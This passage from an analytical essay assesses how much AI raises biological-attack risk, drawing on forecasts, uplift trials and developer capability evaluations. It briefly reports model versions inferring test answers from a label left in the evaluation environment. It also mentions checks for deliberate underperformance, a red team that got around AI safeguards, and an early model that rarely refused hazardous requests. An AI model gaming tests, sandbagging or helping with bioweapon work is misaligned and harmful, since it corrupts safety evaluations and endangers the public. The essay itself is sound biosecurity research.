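Across all eleven, the median yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% in the baseline (interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% in the main AI scenario (interval 0.1% to 3.3%). Righetti concludes that these estimates are similar to his own, though somewhat lower. That is a fair description of the probabilities themselves, but the six experts expected AI to make much less difference than he did.

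| | Experts' medians | Increase | Righetti | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable population | 75,000 to 350,000 | 4.7 times | 89,000 to 981,000 | 11 times |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.2% to 0.6% | 3 times | 0.15% to 1.05% | 7 times |
| Expected deaths a year | 5,000 to 7,000 | 1.4 times | 2,000 to 14,000 | 7 times |

An AI developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how much risk AI adds, and estimates of this differ widely. The experts' medians imply 2,000 added deaths a year, compared with Righetti's 12,000. The difference between two medians can mislead, because the medians may come from different experts. The typical expert probably did not expect three times as many epidemics but only 1.4 times as many deaths. Each expert's own before-and-after ratio would be a better guide.

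The estimates also become less certain at each stage of the model. The reviewers' 90% range spans a factor of about 10 for the capable population, 100 for the yearly chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. The range widens because the model multiplies uncertain numbers. If two independent, log-normally distributed numbers each have a range spanning a factor of 10, the range of their product spans a factor of about 26, and multiplying by more uncertain numbers widens it further. Estimates of how many people AI makes capable therefore deserve more confidence than estimates of how many people will die.

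The group medians hide a good deal of disagreement. For several factors, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft, their agreement with him is weak evidence that he is right. People asked for an unfamiliar number tend to stay close to one they have just seen. Righetti acknowledges this drawback of giving the reviewers detailed information. Their estimate of the capable population in the AI scenario is about a third of his, so they did not simply copy him. But a sample of eleven is too small to establish how much they would have differed without the draft.

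The larger survey avoids this problem because its respondents did not see Righetti's estimates. But he used it to set some of his model's inputs, so the survey, the model and the review are not three independent sources. He gave little weight to the survey's forecasts of intent, some of which seemed unreasonably high to him and may have come from people who misread the question. He also discounted the answers about whether a release could cause an epidemic, which fell into two clusters. These choices may be sensible, but they bring the result closer to his own judgement.

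A more basic objection is that nobody can score these forecasts, because twenty years without such an epidemic would be likely whether the annual risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

Parry and colleagues did, however, score forecasters on an intermediate result, a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices with only the internet to complete all three, and 27% of those who also had AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%, while virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. These forecaster groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the results only weakly suggest that knowing the science does not make someone good at predicting how novices will do.

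Specialists underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much the models of mid-2025 would help novices in a laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, readers can't correct for both by adjusting every forecast the same way.

The trial result changed risk forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters said they would respond more strongly if half of the novices with AI succeeded in a future trial. Their median forecast would then be 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% that Williams and colleagues found for a scenario in which half of non-experts make a virus.

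The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial result most accurately still disagreed about the risk. The middle half of their initial risk forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventyfold range. The whole group's answers were closer together in the second survey, but by then people had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may simply have moved toward the group.

Explicit numbers are better than words like "unlikely" because two people who use the same word may disagree by a factor of a hundred without noticing. Others can also check numbers for errors, such as the difference between 63% and 41%, and see which disagreements a trial could settle. But an estimate is only as clear as the question it answers. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. The 2007 chemical attacks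 in Iraq would qualify under a loose reading of the question, but they may not be what the experts had in mind.

The forecasts are more useful for comparing options than for setting limits, because errors that affect both sides of a comparison partly cancel. If a developer promised to keep the yearly risk below 0.5%, the errors would not cancel in this way. The middle half of the forecasts in the first survey by Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005% to 1%, which includes values well below that limit and values above it.

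## What controlled experiments have found

About a dozen experiments have compared people using AI with people who have only the internet. The largest is the trial whose result Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. Most of the others took place outside the laboratory, with researchers scoring participants' written plans or answers to questions. This is cheaper and safer than laboratory work, but the scores don't measure how often participants would succeed, because a plan with nine sound steps and one fatal mistake may score highly even though it would fail.

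### Written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which the research organisation RAND gave twelve teams of three researchers seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a fictional attack. Eight teams could use the internet and one of two language models from summer 2023, and the other four had only the internet. Experts rated the plans on a nine-point scale and found none of them viable. According to the training company AI CERTs, teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64).

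With twelve teams, the exercise could have detected only a large effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to AI, and the results of three extra teams support this view. Two knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last of the fifteen even though both had AI. The third was skilled at getting around AI safeguards and came first. Mouton and colleagues credit its careful reading of scientific papers, not the model. Its plan also did not go through a review stage that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

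In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Some used only the internet, while others also used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant. Experts might well gain more because they can judge the model's answers, but the study was too small to establish that they did.

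In Meta's 2024 trial of Llama 3, pairs of participants had six hours to write a plan, and access to the model made no significant difference.

Larger differences appeared in 2025. In a trial by Anthropic, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had only about eight to ten people. A plan's score can rise about 2.5-fold, from a quarter of the available marks to nearly two-thirds, without the plan becoming workable. In a report on a previous model earlier that year, Anthropic said that even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail.

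Anthropic's more recent trials have recruited experts. When writing a laboratory protocol, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In April 2026, Anthropic reported two more trials in the system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. In the virology trial, participants' protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 with only the internet. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives average scores from 0.27 out of 1 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent, which means it carries out a series of steps by itself. Another summary puts the control group at 0.37, so the improvement could be from 1.8-fold to 2.5-fold.

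I find the number of critical failures more useful than the score, because a single one may be enough to stop a project. If critical failures occur randomly and independently across protocols, the share of protocols with none is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average number per protocol.

| Average critical failures | Share of protocols with none |
|---|---|
| 11.6 (internet only) | About 1 in 110,000 |
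| 6.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.14% |
| 4.3 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 1.4% |
| 1 (hypothetical) | 37% |

These shares only illustrate the general pattern, because real failures are not independent and a weak protocol tends to have several. But they show how scores could rise steadily through several generations of models while almost no protocol works, and how the success rate could then climb quickly. Evaluators judged none of the 2026 plans fully viable, but we can infer little from that about how soon the success rate might start to climb.

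### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found one of the largest effects in any of these studies. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet plus several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

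The 4.16 may be a ratio of odds. It is probably not a simple ratio of correct answers, because the paper describes a roughly fourfold improvement as the most extreme result on any one set, and an average cannot exceed the most extreme result. If it is a ratio of odds and the control group got 20% of the answers right, the group with AI would get about 51% right, or 2.5 times as many.

The evidence also comes from fewer people than the total of 57 suggests. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, usually did one coding task each. The comparison with experts may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

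In many cases, the AI models scored higher on their own than novices who used them, so a novice could often have done better by copying the model's answer. Copying an answer is enough on a test, but in a laboratory someone still has to do the work, notice when it goes wrong and decide what to ask next. Large gains on computer-based tests are therefore good evidence that AI gives novices better information, but weaker evidence that it lets them complete a laboratory project.

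### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five using only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the internet-only group, which imply that either two or three had succeeded. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the results do not show what participants could have done alone.

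*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. Three of the tasks together model the core of the work needed to produce a virus, although the virus used in the trial does not cause disease. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

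The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They turned off the models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it.

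| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People with AI did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across everyone in the trial. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, which is a significant difference (p = 0.025). But the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and five independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 12% of the time.

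### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, far higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By my calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

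The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI on core completion runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. This is evidence against the ten-point gain Righetti assumes in his main scenario, at least for mid-2025 models and eight weeks of work. But the result, though not statistically significant, still leaves room for a large change in risk. In his model, an extra 6.9% of science graduates succeeding in the laboratory would add about 360,000 people to the capable population, four times his baseline of 89,000. The real number would be lower, because the trial's tasks are easier than the work he has in mind.

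Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They consider it unlikely that the average effect on a task is greater than about 2.6-fold.

### Intermediate steps and time

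The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people in the AI group than in the other group reached every step except the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's own summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend. The steps are not independent evidence, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at later steps. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people progress is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

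AI also saved time on growing cells. Half of the people with AI had succeeded after 31 days, compared with 45 days for people without it, and people with AI typically needed three attempts instead of four. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so part of the difference may come from what they chose to do first. AI produced no significant time saving on the three later tasks or on the core sequence.

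Participants with AI sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. Those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups most often named YouTube as helpful. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

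The British government's AI Security Institute reached a much more worrying conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the report as finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. The UK government went further when it announced the report, saying that AI was helping non-experts succeed at work previously out of their reach.

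The institute's statement that novices "can succeed" is consistent with Active Site's trial, in which four people with AI completed the core tasks. But five people completed them without AI, so some novices could already do this work. The institute may have used different tasks or given participants more help. Comparing its results with the trial's would require its success rates with and without AI, which the statement does not include.

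### Wrong advice from the models

One explanation for the Active Site result is that the models often gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) analyzes participants' conversations and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, did the analysis with RAND. They focused on a design choice that participants had to make on a computer before the hands-on part of the DNA task.

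In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI had made this choice correctly and only 12 then completed the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill. But the original coding counted anyone who requested the right materials as correct, even if they also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt. Only 33 had chosen the right materials, and four of these then used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

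The 41% may be too high for the whole group, since the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the rest. So it gives a generous estimate of what better advice on this one point could have done. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If a third of those had also completed the other two core tasks, as in the trial, about eight of the 77 (11%) would have finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. A rate of 11% would be a real gain, but still well below the 27% that the median forecaster expected.

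Better advice might help more than this, because people who did not waste weeks on a wrong design would have had more time for everything else. However, 14 people in the internet group completed the DNA task without AI, so ordinary searching worked about as well as using the models.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. The second improvement may matter more for novices. Hong and colleagues suggested that novices had gained less than tests of the models implied, partly because they did not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. A model that answers poor questions well removes some of that difficulty.

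This means the 2025 trial is out of date as a measure of how much AI can help novices today. We still don't know how many would now succeed, because Rodriguez and colleagues tested newer models on old questions, and neither of the laboratory trials with published success rates used a 2026 model. I expect a repeat of the Active Site trial would find more uplift, but better advice on one design choice is too little evidence to say how much.

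Righetti, who helped run the trial, also argues in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that a trial may underestimate what people will eventually achieve. Many participants were slow to learn to use the models well, and outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Four new frontier models also came out while the trial was running. He proposes running large trials about twice a year and using faster tests of the models in between. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and he thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

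### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Even perfect advice might not be enough if the main obstacle is tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* holds that a lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill remains a significant barrier for non-experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach such skills better than text, which would explain why participants valued YouTube so highly.

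Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this barrier is weaker than it sounds, because the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse do not require it.

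Their evidence is that many people have learned the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some of them still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. These figures show that the skills are common, but most of these people had teachers, so the figures are weaker evidence of what somebody could learn alone and in secret.

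The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point because nobody taught the participants. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the internet group managed it within eight weeks, which supports Jia and colleagues. The low success rate for producing the virus seems to support the other side. The low rate for assembling DNA is weaker evidence for that side, because the reanalysis found that many people in the AI group failed before manual skill could have made the difference.

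Researchers also disagree about whether AI can supply the expert judgment. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, suggests that people call some knowledge tacit only because it consists of many scattered facts that take them years of experience to absorb. A language model can store these facts, which may be how o3 outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions. If this is right, a novice could learn the manual skills through practice and leave much of the judgment to the model.

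Active Site's participants had roughly that combination, and it did not raise the number who finished. Those who argue that tacit knowledge is a barrier can cite this result, while SecureBio can reply that the models' judgment was often wrong. A trial with newer models could help settle the question. If participants get correct advice and still only about 5% finish, manual skill or something else in the laboratory is holding them back. If the share who finish rises sharply, bad advice was a large part of the problem.

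Risk depends on how long a skill takes to learn, as well as on whether people can learn it at all. Under Righetti's halving rule, a barrier that takes a few months to overcome would stop many would-be attackers but leave a substantial minority. One that takes years would stop almost all of them, unless AI shortened that time.

These findings don't apply directly to people who already have the skills. Both laboratory trials recruited novices, and trials with experts have so far measured written work. METR explains that expert trials are harder to run because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success on new research is difficult to define. The experts Transformer interviewed mostly worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and thought AI would help a disgruntled virologist more than an untrained person.

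### What the trials reveal about the success curve

The written trials measured the quality of a text, so they provide no points on the success curve. The Active Site trial provides one for the core tasks. After eight weeks, the success rate was about 5% with AI and 7% without. Participants worked half-days, for a maximum of 156 hours, so these could equally be read as the rates after about one month of full-time work.

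These rates are much higher than the survey median of 0.8% for science graduates after three months, but they describe different amounts of work. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants could complete the core tasks separately without joining them into one project. A success rate for the whole project would be lower. But the trial might also understate what a determined person could do, because participants could not study between sessions or ask another person for advice, and each had only eight weeks.

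Growing cells is the only core task for which the trial data cover a useful part of the curve. The AI group reached a 50% chance of success in 31 days instead of 45, or about 31% less time. If AI shortened a whole project by the same proportion, about 1.45 times as many would-be attackers would last long enough to finish under the halving rule. But the trial found no such reduction on the harder tasks, and one slow task can delay a project even if AI speeds up the rest.

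The trial also provides little evidence about persistence, because volunteers received hourly pay and a bonus for completing it. 84% met the attendance requirement for the full eight weeks, whereas under the halving rule, only half of the would-be attackers who last one month last two. People who volunteer for a trial may also differ in ability. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of success at growing cells, so a typical member of the public would probably have done worse.

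The trial also lasted only eight weeks, whereas most of the successes expected in the survey estimates involved six months or more of effort. The AI group was further along on most tasks when the trial ended. With more time, it might have completed more projects than the internet group, or the internet group might have caught up. A longer trial that recorded who had succeeded after two, four and six months could distinguish between these possibilities, though it could not show how long someone who was unpaid and risked arrest would keep going.

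## How developers and governments evaluate dual-use capability

Human trials like Active Site's are too slow to guide most release decisions. Developers and governments therefore rely mainly on tests that take days or weeks, most of which don't involve a person using the model. These tests measure dual-use capability, meaning knowledge and skill that help with ordinary research but could also help with an attack.

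### From a test result to a release decision

The industry calls the whole procedure a frontier capability assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes it as a way to determine whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety.

A developer usually starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. They are inexpensive and can be repeated on every version of a model. Specialists then "red-team" the model, meaning they try to get dangerous help from it and judge how useful the answers would be. Sometimes the developer also uses a human trial. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, and adds safeguards or restricts access if the model has reached the threshold or might have.

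Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the steps from early testing to public release. Google runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the dangerous level. If a model crosses the threshold, specialists assess how close it is to that level and the company draws up a response. Once a model has reached the level, Google tests its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and writes a safety case. Google can release the model publicly only after an internal governance body decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

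Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, it may also consider what other companies' public models can do. If a competitor's model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model adds little risk. If every developer reasons this way, the baseline moves with each release and the total risk can keep growing.

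Developers often act before they have firm evidence. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the agent as having High biological capability in July 2025, which activated extra safeguards. OpenAI called this a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It gives GPT-6 Astra the same rating, also as a precaution, and says that laboratory trials may eventually change its conclusion. A High rating therefore means that OpenAI cannot comfortably rule out the capability, even if it has not seen novices succeed.

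A developer may also skip part of an evaluation by comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections (Anthropic's package of measures against misuse and theft) as Claude Opus 4.8. This saves time, but any error in the older model's assessment carries over to the newer model's.

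Outside testers have to work fast. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Three weeks is enough time to run benchmarks and interview a model, but not to run a three-month laboratory trial. SecureBio still found that an early version rarely refused one kind of hazardous request when OpenAI's separate filters were off, and in response OpenAI supplied a version that always refused it.

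### Whom the thresholds describe

The three largest Western developers each have two levels for biology.

| Developer and level | Actor | What the model would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novice | Creating a known severe threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert, or no person at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without human help |
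| Anthropic, CB-1 | Person with a basic technical background | Making a known weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Anyone who lacks rare expert talent | Developing a new weapon |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

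OpenAI, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, both define their levels by what a person could do. Neither definition gives a number of people or a length of time, so a speed-up counts only if it enables somebody to do a task they otherwise could not. Anthropic's May 2025 threshold did assume an attacker with up to a year. Anthropic also noted that Claude Mythos Preview might save even experts substantial time (*Section 2*), but this observation was not part of the threshold.

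Google's critical level is closer to a risk estimate. Expected harm depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, so a speed-up or a larger capable population could bring a model to that level even if no single person gained a completely new ability. The drawback is that a benchmark alone can't show whether a model has reached it. Google also describes its actors by their resources, not their training. A biologist with a doctorate and a beginner have the same resources if each has $20,000, but in Righetti's model their starting chances of success in the laboratory differ by a factor of 20 or more.

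None of the threshold definitions mentions state attackers. Anthropic came closest in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, where it wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it still placed the model below CB-2. A model can therefore substantially help capable groups without crossing either of Anthropic's thresholds, because one concerns people with basic training and the other concerns replacing the rarest experts.

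The two thresholds are also far enough apart that a model can improve substantially without its rating changing. ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 have the same High rating, despite sixteen months of progress in biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms the newer model's rating. The rating would be the same even if the share of novices who could succeed had risen from 2% to 20% in that time.

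Anthropic has partly moved away from such yes-or-no ratings. Its February 2026 policy puts more weight on overall risk assessments, and the company now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models together. This should make gradual increases easier to notice, but it also leaves more to the company's judgement.

### What the latest assessments found

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests for the novice threshold. In three of them, the bar is about the 80th percentile of expert scores. In the fourth, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the bar is the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question.

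| Test | Questions | Bar | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. This adjustment decides the result of the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and the adjustment adds 16. If the 16 were all refusals and Astra would have done as well on them as on the other 44, its score would be about 86%, which is still above the bar. But the adjusted score can also rise just because a model refuses more questions, and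 OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its scores to more refusals, not to improved ability in biology.

Astra met three of the four thresholds. It failed on errors in well-known published procedures but passed on errors in procedures that were never published, the opposite of what one would expect if it had simply memorised the literature. The thresholds may be part of the explanation, because one is based on 19 experts and the other on 12, and with 12 people the 80th percentile depends on two or three of them. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may be close to the point where they no longer distinguish between strong models, and may retire them.

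For the expert threshold, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra scored below the bar on all four. On the one test OpenAI kept from earlier assessments, it scored 0.528 against a bar of 0.600, nearly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore concluded that Astra had not reached Critical. The bars for the three new tests are provisional, and OpenAI set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

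These tests measure what the model can predict by itself, whereas the threshold is about how much an expert could do with it. A model that makes mediocre predictions might still help an expert a lot if it writes software, reads papers and plans experiments well. Good predictions might also add little for an expert who already has specialised tools. Only a trial with experts could measure how much the model helps them.

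One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring shows that such measurements can be unreliable. The model had to pick out the proteins in each group of five that bind to a target, without being told that each group contained exactly one. Some versions of the model worked out the number from a label that the test's designers had left in the computer environment. Astra scored 0%, although picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so its score probably reflected its approach to the task more than its knowledge of proteins.

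SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a different set of benchmarks. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. In 2025, o3 had matched the best team of virologists on it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the test, slightly higher on another benchmark and lower on two others. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and saw no distinct step change in biological capability.

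Agents have improved more clearly. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model has to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers. GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from 78% to 107% across tasks. Sandbrink's distinction between chatbots and biological design tools weakens when a chatbot can rebuild the tools, and an assessment that covers only one of the two will miss part of the risk.

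OpenAI has also begun to test skills closer to daily research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory evaluations, in which a model estimates which hypotheses an experiment will support, develops new methods for computational biology, or carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests for the High and Critical levels separately from "additional informational assessments", whose results can shape a company's judgement without triggering a threshold.

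Anthropic has become less certain of its conclusions as its models have improved. It rated Mythos 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again with some uncertainty, but still takes precautions with the model. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, and the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

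Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against Google's tracked and critical levels. The assessment includes outside testing and a check on whether the model recognised it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

The British AI Security Institute tests models from several developers, so its results don't depend on how one company designs its benchmarks. In its December 2025 trends report, it found that the best models outscored experts with doctorates by up to 90% at troubleshooting lab work. Novices with a language model were nearly five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology task. Both figures are relative, so using them in a risk estimate also requires the baseline rates.

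### Tests built to feed a risk estimate

Righetti started with a risk model and asked what a test would have to measure for its result to be used directly in the model. His laboratory test gives science graduates three months to attempt a task, and an AI system reaches the threshold if it raises their success rate by ten percentage points. His planning test gives people two weeks to write an attack plan, and the threshold is a score of 7 out of 9 from judges. A system that reaches both thresholds corresponds to his main scenario, in which risk rises sevenfold.

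Unlike OpenAI's or Anthropic's definitions, the laboratory threshold states who the people are, how long they have and how large the gain must be. Evaluators who disagreed about whether a model had reached it could therefore run a trial to find out.

The trial would have to be larger than any so far. If 6.6% of the control group succeeded, as in Active Site's trial, and AI raised that rate by ten percentage points, a trial of Active Site's size would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require roughly 160 people in each group, about twice as many as in Active Site's trial. If only 1% of the control group succeeded, which is Righetti's own baseline for graduates, about 85 people in each group would be enough.

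The planning threshold costs less to test but is harder to interpret. An average of 7 could mean that every plan scored 7, or that half scored 9 and half scored 5. If only plans that score 8 or more would work, none of the plans in the first case would work, but half of those in the second would. Reporting the share of plans at or above a stated score would be more useful. Judges also cannot try a plan to see whether it works, so they may agree on a score and all be wrong.

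The laboratory result also applies to only a minority of would-be attackers, because most would give up before three months. Nearly all would-be attackers would last the two weeks of the planning test.

### How one score can imply different risks

Suppose a laboratory trial like Righetti's finds that 4% of novices succeed with AI after three months, compared with 1% without it. The next table applies these rates to the 100 hypothetical novices from the time-based model, 60 of whom stop after one month. All three tools would get the same result in the trial.

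| | Success at 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Expected successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1% | 4% | 8% | 1.05 |
| Tool that helps only around the third month | 0% | 4% | 4% | 8% | 1.8 |
| Tool that halves the time needed | 0.5% | 4% | 8% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Tool that also helps people start quickly | 3% | 4% | 8% | 10% | 4.1 |

The gain ranges from 0.75 to 3.05 successes, a fourfold difference that a single measurement at three months cannot detect. Most of that difference comes from the 60 people who stop after a month. A trial that recorded successes at one, three and six months would distinguish the tools at little extra cost, because the participants are already in the laboratory.

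Results by skill group matter even more. The table below shows Righetti's baseline with laboratory success raised by ten percentage points in one group at a time and everything else unchanged.

| Group that gains ten points | Newly capable people | Added yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 10,000 | 0.06 percentage points |
| Science graduates | 520,000 | 0.31 points |
| Everyone else | 5.2 million | 1.04 points |

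If an evaluator reported only that "users" gained ten points, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.04. Per newly capable person, though, PhDs add about ten times as much risk as graduates, because Righetti assumes they have a higher intent rate. A benchmark score is even less informative because it compares a model with experts, so it cannot show which of the three groups would do better with the model's help.

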